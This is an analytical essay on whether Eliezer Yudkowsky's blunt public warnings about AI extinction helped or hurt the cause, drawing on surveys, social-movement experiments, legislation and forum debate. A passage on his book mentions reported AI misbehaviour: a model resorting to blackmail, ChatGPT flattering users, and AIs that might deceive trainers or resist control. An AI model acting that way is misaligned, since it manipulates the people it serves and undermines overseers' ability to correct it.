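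Yudkowsky has made one modest claim of direct influence. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he recalled that people planning a national ban on new data centres had asked for his opinion. He told them the ban would not protect people from AI built elsewhere, and they later added a ban on exporting GPUs to countries without similar rules. He said he was "amazed, awed, and a little humbled" that his words had plausibly made any difference.

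He did not name the proposal, but his description fits the AI Data Center Moratorium Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced on 25 March 2026. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), the bill would halt AI data centres until the country had strong safeguards, and ban exports of AI computing infrastructure to countries without them. The announcement cites the pause letter and remarks by Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, but not Yudkowsky. The omission doesn't disprove his account, since politicians may prefer to quote people who run AI companies.

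If Yudkowsky is right, he influenced one provision, not the whole bill. Sanders was already calling for a moratorium in February, when *‘Slow this thing down’* reported him saying it would "slow down the revolution and protect workers". Yudkowsky also made his point in a private exchange, so the episode provides little evidence about blunt public warnings, although his fame may have been why the planners asked him.

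By September 2026 Sen. Bernie Sanders had moved much closer to the TIME essay's position. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from his office, announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI until a federal regulator sets safety rules. The bill would also direct the United States to seek international agreements against building superintelligence anywhere. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described him as siding with "doomers".

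Few politicians have joined Bernie Sanders in calling for a pause on AI. For *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026), Axios asked possible Democratic presidential candidates about his proposal. None embraced it, but almost none criticised it either. Rahm Emanuel, a former mayor of Chicago, came closest to criticising it when he said, "A pause is fine — but then what?" The lack of ridicule suggests that a pause is now inside the Overton window, even if it isn't popular.

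### Whether an extreme demand helps moderates

Researchers who study social movements call the third claim a positive radical flank effect. A movement's most extreme members may help its moderates by making them look reasonable in comparison, or hurt them by making the whole movement look unreasonable. *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate* roughly divides people worried about AI into radicals, such as MIRI and PauseAI, who want costly restrictions on development, and moderates, who look for cheap precautions that companies might accept. One EA Forum reader defended Yudkowsky's essay by arguing that the little evidence available suggests extreme talk or action can increase support for moderates.

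Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested the idea in two online experiments with 2,772 participants in all. Participants read about one campaigning group and then about a second, moderate group, whose description was the same for everyone. The researchers separately varied whether the first group's demands and methods were moderate or radical, so they could tell which of the two affected support for the second group.

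In the first experiment, on animal rights, the first group wanted either better conditions on factory farms or an end to eating animals and using animal products. It either held peaceful marches and teach-ins or blocked traffic, doused meat trucks in blood and entrails, and sometimes advocated violence against farmers. In the second experiment, on climate change, the first group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over fifteen years or to end all use of fossil fuels within one. Its members either marched peacefully or damaged energy companies' property and threw stones at their employees' cars.

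When one group used radical methods, average support for the moderate group rose from 5.01 to 5.25 in the animal rights experiment and from 69.3 to 73.2 in the climate experiment, which used a different scale. Both gains were small, about a seventh of a standard deviation. Participants also saw the moderate group as less radical and identified with it more, which Simpson and colleagues think explains the extra support.

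Radical demands had no significant effect on support for the moderates in either experiment, but they greatly reduced support for the group that made them. In the animal rights experiment, support for that group fell from 4.46 to 2.53 when it made the radical demand, a larger drop than radical methods caused.

This is a problem for Yudkowsky's defenders, because his demand was radical but his methods were essays and interviews. The experiments are not evidence that asking for a worldwide moratorium made a six-month pause more popular. The contrast might have made a pause more appealing to people who mistook the airstrike sentence for a call to violence, but his defenders would not want to rely on that misreading. Neither experiment was about AI, and people may react differently to it.

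Simpson and colleagues did not find that extremists hurt moderates, but they suggested when this might happen. Their participants read about the two groups in quick succession, which makes a contrast more likely. With more time in between, people might extend their dislike of the first group to the second. Moderates might also suffer if opponents convinced the public that the two groups were really one. Some opponents tried this after the attack on Sam Altman's home by blaming "doomers" in general.

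### Honesty as a defence

The EA Forum reader who invoked the flank effect also argued that Yudkowsky had shown integrity, because someone who thinks disaster is 99 per cent likely cannot be expected to suggest only better alignment research. A critic answered that people who know they are far more pessimistic than other experts should be cautious about extreme action based on their own estimate. But the critic conceded that recommending such action to governments is much less objectionable, because governments will also hear from experts with more typical views. This concession removes most of the objection to Yudkowsky speaking out.

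The forum's readers also disagreed about whether his proposal depends on his near-certainty. One, who put the chance of doom below 20 per cent, called the plan "absolutely insane" at that risk. Another replied that even a 15 per cent chance of extinction should frighten people far more than nuclear war does. If the second reader is right, Yudkowsky could have made the same demand while sounding much less sure that everyone would die, though honesty would still have required him to give his own estimate when asked.

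MIRI has a policy of candour, which it sees as a good default and a way to get important ideas into public discussion. One commenter on its strategy worried about what would happen if MIRI relied entirely on the claim that alignment is hard. If researchers then seemed to make progress, even illusory progress, MIRI might lose too much trust to switch to another warning. Another commenter thought MIRI should say what it believed regardless, and that people should trust it less if it turned out to be wrong.

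### Separating Yudkowsky's influence from other causes

Yudkowsky's effect on public opinion is hard to measure because so much else happened at the same time. ChatGPT was four months old when his essay appeared, and GPT-4 had come out two weeks earlier, followed by the pause letter. Hinton left Google at the start of May and began warning about the technology he had helped create, and the extinction statement followed at the end of that month.

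The most useful repeated survey comes from the Existential Risk Observatory. In *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, Otto describes how each round asked roughly 300 American adults to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within a century. The question does not mention AI, so respondents list it only if they think of it themselves.

| Survey | Share naming AI |
|---|---|
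| December 2022 | 7% |
| April 2023 | 12% |
| April 2024 | 15% |
| Latest survey | 24% |

The increase between the first two surveys is the one that Yudkowsky's interviews and essay could have helped to cause. ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the pause letter also came early enough to contribute, but Hinton's departure and the extinction statement came too late. The Existential Risk Observatory thought that coverage of ChatGPT might be responsible, and at least 80 per cent of the people in each of its April 2023 groups had heard of the program. Nobody can divide the five-point increase among these possible causes without surveys taken just before and just after the essay.

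Awareness rose by only three points in the following year, despite Hinton's warnings, the extinction statement and Schumer's forum. Chance could easily produce a difference that small in samples of this size. Politicians and scientists apparently changed how they talked about extinction without many more members of the public thinking of AI as a cause of it.

The largest increase came after April 2024, more than a year after the TIME essay. Yudkowsky may have contributed through his book with Soares, but by then many others were also warning the public. The Philadelphia Inquirer described a drive in 2026 to reach the public through sponsored social media posts, influencers such as the YouTube star Hank Green, and a documentary whose trailer had 5.8 million views on YouTube. AI systems had also become much more capable, which gave people reasons to worry apart from any warnings.

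Otto calls the method rough, because some respondents did not take the questions seriously, and puts little weight on the exact figure of 24 per cent. He is more confident that awareness is rising, and reports that people who are aware of the risk often support strong measures such as a government-mandated pause. But he thinks majority support for regulation aimed specifically at extinction risk is still unlikely. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) suggests that warnings about extinction may not easily win that support because people avoid reminders of their own death, misjudge exponential growth and find it hard to engage with dangers unconnected to their own lives.

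General hostility to AI is more common than fear of extinction, and much of that hostility has other causes. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* cites an NBC survey in which 46 per cent of Americans had a negative impression of AI and 26 per cent a positive one. It describes parents worried about chatbots, unions defending jobs and residents who object to the water and electricity that data centres use. When a Michigan township considered a data centre in September 2025, more than a hundred people spoke against it. The largest AI safety protest in American history, held in San Francisco the following March with Soares among the speakers, drew about 200 people. Brian Merchant, a journalist who covers AI and labour, said that Sanders's talk of existential risk was "alienating" some people on the labour left.

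## The case that the message and the messenger put people off

Some of Yudkowsky's sharpest critics share his fear of superintelligence but wish someone else would explain it. They dislike how he dresses and answers questions, and some think he has never set out his argument properly. Others worry that he has driven away allies, made opponents more resistant, or even helped speed up AI. Most of them rely on their own reactions and those of people they know. Researchers have run a few experiments on which messages change minds, but none isolates Yudkowsky's effect as a speaker.

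### His manner and dress

One EA Forum writer, who believes that AI threatens human survival, thanked Yudkowsky for his work and begged him to stop making public appearances. Yudkowsky had just appeared on the podcast Doom Debates, after being offered $10,000 to debate an anonymous "AI lab director" who interrupted, shouted and swore. The writer conceded that Yudkowsky may have looked sane by comparison, but argued that respected people protect their reputations by choosing their opponents carefully. The writer also objected to Yudkowsky's steampunk-style outfit, which they thought a charismatic speaker with impeccable credentials might get away with. According to TIME's 2023 profile of him, Yudkowsky did not attend high school or college.

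The writer's only figures come from a Reddit poll in which 300 of 571 people said Yudkowsky should not be taken seriously. The voters were self-selected, and the result doesn't show whether the 300 objected to his clothes or his argument.

LessWrong readers had a similar dispute in 2023 over his fedora, a hat that some internet users associate with resentful, socially awkward men. One reader thought he should give it up if that made saving the world even slightly more likely. Another replied that telling people how to dress "gives off the vibe of fakeness and cults". Yudkowsky said he wore it because he liked how it looked, and that he was open to suggestions for other hats.

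Yudkowsky's way of answering questions matters more, because listeners who cannot follow him have no argument to judge. In 2025 he appeared on the podcast of Ezra Klein, a New York Times columnist. Klein suggested that companies already get AI to do roughly what they want most of the time, and could keep correcting it as it improves. Several LessWrong readers, including admirers of Yudkowsky, thought he never gave a clear answer. One said that a friend who likes Klein's show could not follow him. Another noticed that Yudkowsky brought up a boy whose chatbot had encouraged him to kill himself to point out that nobody had programmed it to do so. This reader thought most people telling that story would at least have mentioned that the boy died.

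A more sympathetic listener blamed the format, saying that longer interviews give Yudkowsky time to find an analogy that suits the host, and that when he asks hosts to play a rogue AI "you can really hear the gears turning in their heads". But another listener gave his long interview with Fridman four out of ten and asked why he had brought no notes for an audience of millions. A third found the top comments on Fridman's Reddit forum more favorable to Yudkowsky than to Altman, whom Fridman had also interviewed, and thought Yudkowsky came across as weird but also "quite transparently genuine". These accounts are anecdotal and come mostly from people who already followed the subject.

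The closest thing to a test is the April 2023 experiment with seven media items, in which the Existential Risk Observatory also asked about a six-month pause. Support was highest among participants who watched one of two professors, Stuart Russell on CNN or Gary Marcus on CNBC. Of these participants, 54 per cent said that labs should pause, compared with an average of 39 per cent across all the items. But Yudkowsky's essay and the Russell video tied for the largest increase in how likely people said they were to vote in a referendum on a pause, at 1.5 points on a ten-point scale. That measures how much people cared about the question, not which way they would vote.

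The outlet may have mattered as much as the speaker. More than 80 per cent of participants expressed some trust in TIME, CNN, CNBC or The Economist. The figures for the two Fox News items were 55 and 62 per cent, and those items mostly had weaker effects. One commenter warned that people on the recruitment platform were unusually liberal and educated, and that 74 per cent had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump.

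To isolate the effect of the messenger, researchers would have to give people the same words from different speakers. A survey researcher on the EA Forum thought this would be fairly easy. The researcher also doubted a popular theory that "nerdy white men" put other people off the subject, because women in the surveys supported a pause more than men did.

### The missing written case

The 2023 podcasts left some listeners worried but unconvinced, and they went looking for the full argument. The TIME essay helped little because Yudkowsky mostly stated his conclusion and the policy that followed from it. One LessWrong reader wanted a text that took a few hours to read, explained every term and step, and had Yudkowsky's approval as a fair version of the argument to attack. Other readers suggested a technical paper, a series of YouTube videos and the enormous archive of LessWrong itself.

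One reader complained that the technical paper described how an AI might design weapons but not how it would get the factories to make them. A defender replied that nobody can spell out the steps a smarter mind would take. Yudkowsky had made the same point about chess on Bankless, but a chess observer already knows which player is stronger and that the two are opponents, so the comparison gives no reason to think an AI would turn against people.

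In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which gave critics a single text to answer. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) described the book as the closest thing to a canonical case. The three co-founded Mechanize, an AI company, and say critics accuse their work there of endangering the world, so they were also defending themselves.

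Barnett and colleagues thought the book told stories where it needed evidence. In the chapter on why AIs would acquire alien goals, they counted about 800 words of dialogue between two fictional aliens and more than 1,400 words about an invented AI company, but effectively no research on real systems. The book's online appendix does list six kinds of real misbehaviour, including an Anthropic model resorting to blackmail, ChatGPT flattering its users and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues replied that these are rare and look human, not alien. One reader of their essay pointed out that this is not very reassuring, because a superintelligent human with selfish aims would be dangerous too.

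The charge that the theory is unfalsifiable is harder to answer. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI's friendliness reveals little about its goals, because companies train it until it sounds friendly. Barnett and colleagues objected that the same reasoning could lead someone to suspect that a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office plans to poison everyone. If misbehaviour supports the theory and good behaviour never counts against it, no observation of current AI could refute it.

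Yudkowsky and Soares have a partial defence. Behaviour that persists despite training is stronger evidence about an AI's goals than behaviour the company trained it to show. One reader added that some dangers may appear only once systems are capable enough to deceive their trainers. But if a theory makes predictions only about superintelligence, nobody can check it in time. Yudkowsky and Soares would need to say what they would expect to see in weaker systems if they were wrong.

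Barnett and colleagues also denied that engineers will get only one attempt. They expected a long middle stage in which AIs could sometimes resist control but could not take over the world, and in which engineers could find and fix problems. They compared AIs at that stage to Microsoft, which nobody can simply switch off but which cannot conquer humanity. They also rejected the comparison with evolution, on much the same grounds as Pope had.

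The book's argument has nevertheless persuaded some newcomers when Soares presented it. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) polled the audience at a Harvard book talk that March. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, spent 35 answering common objections from Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, and then took audience questions for another 13. Of about 180 people present, 89 answered the poll both before and after. Their average estimate of the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power if companies carried on largely unimpeded rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent.

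Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject before, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised it and two lowered it. The groups are tiny, and their members had chosen to attend a talk about a book with an alarming title. They may also have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, who is MIRI's president and helped write up the results. Even so, the results give no sign that the bluntest version of the message repels newcomers who are willing to listen.

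### Lost allies and the fear of crying wolf

When the TIME essay came out, one EA Forum reader expected it to "just alienate people". The reader thought the proposal would fail, and that its failure would make it harder to work with people who cared about alignment but also wanted to use AI to improve the world. Soon afterwards, the reader wrote that the essay had had far more impact than expected, and that they could now imagine it leading to much more investment in alignment. But the reader was impressed by the attention the essay got, and had no evidence about whether it had driven these allies away. Another forum member thought Yudkowsky could no longer do much damage to others' credibility, because people as different as Hinton, Elon Musk and the historian Yuval Noah Harari were also talking about the risks.

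Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher who once worked at MIRI, gave a more detailed account of how hostility can backfire in *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023). Critch had signed the pause letter and put humanity's chance of surviving the next 50 years at about 20 per cent. He thought people were criticising OpenAI too much, partly because its products and public statements gave them something to criticise, and that this would teach other companies to be less open. He also said that many safety advocates had been "incredibly rude" to Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, between roughly 2015 and 2020, and held them partly responsible for the lower quality of LeCun's later comments on AI risk.

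Critch did not name the people he blamed, and his account of LeCun is one person's recollection. LeCun may simply have disagreed more strongly as the claims became more extreme. However, a LessWrong writer reported that LeCun compared debating people in Yudkowsky's circle to debating creationists and was refusing to do it, but would still talk to Stuart Russell. If that is right, at least one prominent sceptic cared who was making the argument. Although Critch called for empathy, he also wanted governments to ban Microsoft from training large AI models.

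Another EA Forum reader feared that if AI kept improving for a few years without a disaster, people would conclude that the pessimists had overreacted and ignore the next warning. Yudkowsky had not promised a quick disaster on Bankless, and when MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, their median forecast put human-level AI nine years away. But the public may remember the episode's title, "We're All Gonna Die", better than the dates. So far, people show little sign of losing interest. The Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports a rise from the 24 per cent the group had found earlier.

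### Polarisation

Under a post about Yudkowsky's TED talk, two LessWrong readers argued over whether he divides people. One said that commentators who opposed AI safety often brought up his statements with obvious irritation, but did not do this with statements by Hinton or Stephen Hawking. The other thought Yudkowsky was good at avoiding polarising remarks, while Hinton often said things that identified him with one political side. The first reader replied that they were worried about division over AI itself, not between parties, and admitted that people might quote Yudkowsky most simply because he was the loudest.

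Both readers relied only on their impressions. Yudkowsky has at least tried to reach people in both political parties. According to TIME's profile, his 2023 appearances included a podcast hosted by Dan Crenshaw, a Republican congressman from Texas.

Another LessWrong reader feared that Yudkowsky's style would win over half the experts and annoy the rest so much that AI policy would end up gridlocked, like climate policy. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning and found them divided, but less severely than that reader feared. Some saw AI as a controllable tool, while others expected it to become an uncontrollable agent. Although 43 per cent agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks, 77 per cent said technical researchers should be concerned about them.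 Only about one in ten of the people Field contacted replied, and those interested in safety may have been more likely to reply.

The angriest opposition came from accelerationists. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, *Billionaire 'techno-optimist' Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman* (Lichtenberg, 2023) described the venture capitalist as furious at the "doomer" movement. The dismissal gave him a new reason for anger, and technology investors had reasons to oppose a moratorium however politely anyone proposed it. His reaction shows that the movement had made powerful enemies, but it doesn't show that a milder spokesman would have avoided them.

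### The charge that he sped up AI

On 3 February 2023, Altman wrote on Twitter that "eliezer has IMO done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Altman added that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding when few took the idea seriously, and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI (reproduced in the newsletter Smoking Robot, 2023).

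Altman had an obvious motive to tease a man who was accusing companies like his of endangering everyone. But his claim about OpenAI fits Yudkowsky's own complaint that a conference on AI risk had led to OpenAI's founding. Altman could also have pointed to MIRI's history. Yudkowsky and two others founded the institute in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed greater intelligence would bring greater morality. He later decided this assumption was wrong, and MIRI turned to alignment around 2003.

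Nobody knows how much later DeepMind and OpenAI would have appeared without Yudkowsky, or who would have led the field instead. One LessWrong reader thought AI might otherwise have come out of finance or less careful technology companies. Altman's remark predates the Bankless interview by more than two weeks, so it is a criticism of Yudkowsky's earlier work, not his media campaign.

One version of the charge does apply to the campaign, which is that alarm attracts money to the thing people are alarmed about. In spring 2023 a LessWrong writer compared mass attention to the Eye of Sauron, the enemy's gaze in *The Lord of the Rings*. The writer thought Yudkowsky should either avoid such attention or prepare properly for it, and faulted him for passing up a chance to involve Musk. Readers replied that he had been honest with Musk about how hard it would be to spend money usefully on the problem,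 and that the last attempt to involve Musk had produced OpenAI. The writer later withdrew parts of the post but still held that the choice was between avoiding attention and preparing for it.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation for the surge of investment in AI, that ChatGPT drew in investors and the resulting rush made more people worry about extinction. The timing supports this, since ChatGPT came out before Yudkowsky's first big interview. The paper also questions the related complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from harm AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi tested that complaint in an experiment described in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026). People who read about extinction became more concerned about catastrophe and no less concerned about present harms. Regulators and funders might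 still be distracted, because their time and money are limited.

### Whether other messages work better

Thiergart, the MIRI research manager who objected to its shift towards public outreach, hoped it would hire more people to do experiments. She thought working out how regulators could measure whether an AI system was safe was one of the most urgent tasks. Earlier interviews with about 100 AI researchers support her preference for technical arguments. According to Field, the researchers preferred technical texts by people in their own discipline to philosophical ones.

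Field's own experiment suggests that it is hard to change experts' views with any short text. He randomly assigned participants one of four readings: an essay on alignment by Stuart Russell, an older warning about technology by the computer scientist Bill Joy, a vivid scenario of the near future by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a WIRED article that did not mention extinction. Participants rated Russell's the most convincing, but none of the readings changed their views by a statistically significant amount. Only 87 people continued past the reading, so Field could have missed a small effect. Thiergart was also asking for new research, which might persuade people even if a five-minute reading does not.

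The largest test on the general public favours talking about something other than extinction. In October 2025, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* tested three messages on each of six themes on 1,063 Americans. Participants saw four messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling, repeating this fifteen times. Messages about jobs and children did best and those about extinction did worst, although 18- to 24-year-olds ranked extinction fourth. The paper singles out the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book as the kind of message that catches attention and then makes people defensive.

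The researchers did not test that prediction about the title. Their method ranks messages against each other, so a message can finish last without putting anyone off. It also only asked participants to choose between sentences, not to sign a petition or call a politician. Their focus groups also showed a problem with the winning theme. People cared deeply about losing their jobs to AI, but they rarely saw it as a political matter and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Even people who did take political action over jobs or children might ask for retraining schemes or safer chatbots, neither of which would stop anyone from building a superintelligence.

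Some campaigners have kept the message about extinction and looked for new people to deliver it. The Philadelphia Inquirer described a 2026 gathering in Berkeley where people who usually made videos about romance novels, climate change or tech tips learned how to tell their followers that rogue AI could wipe out humanity.
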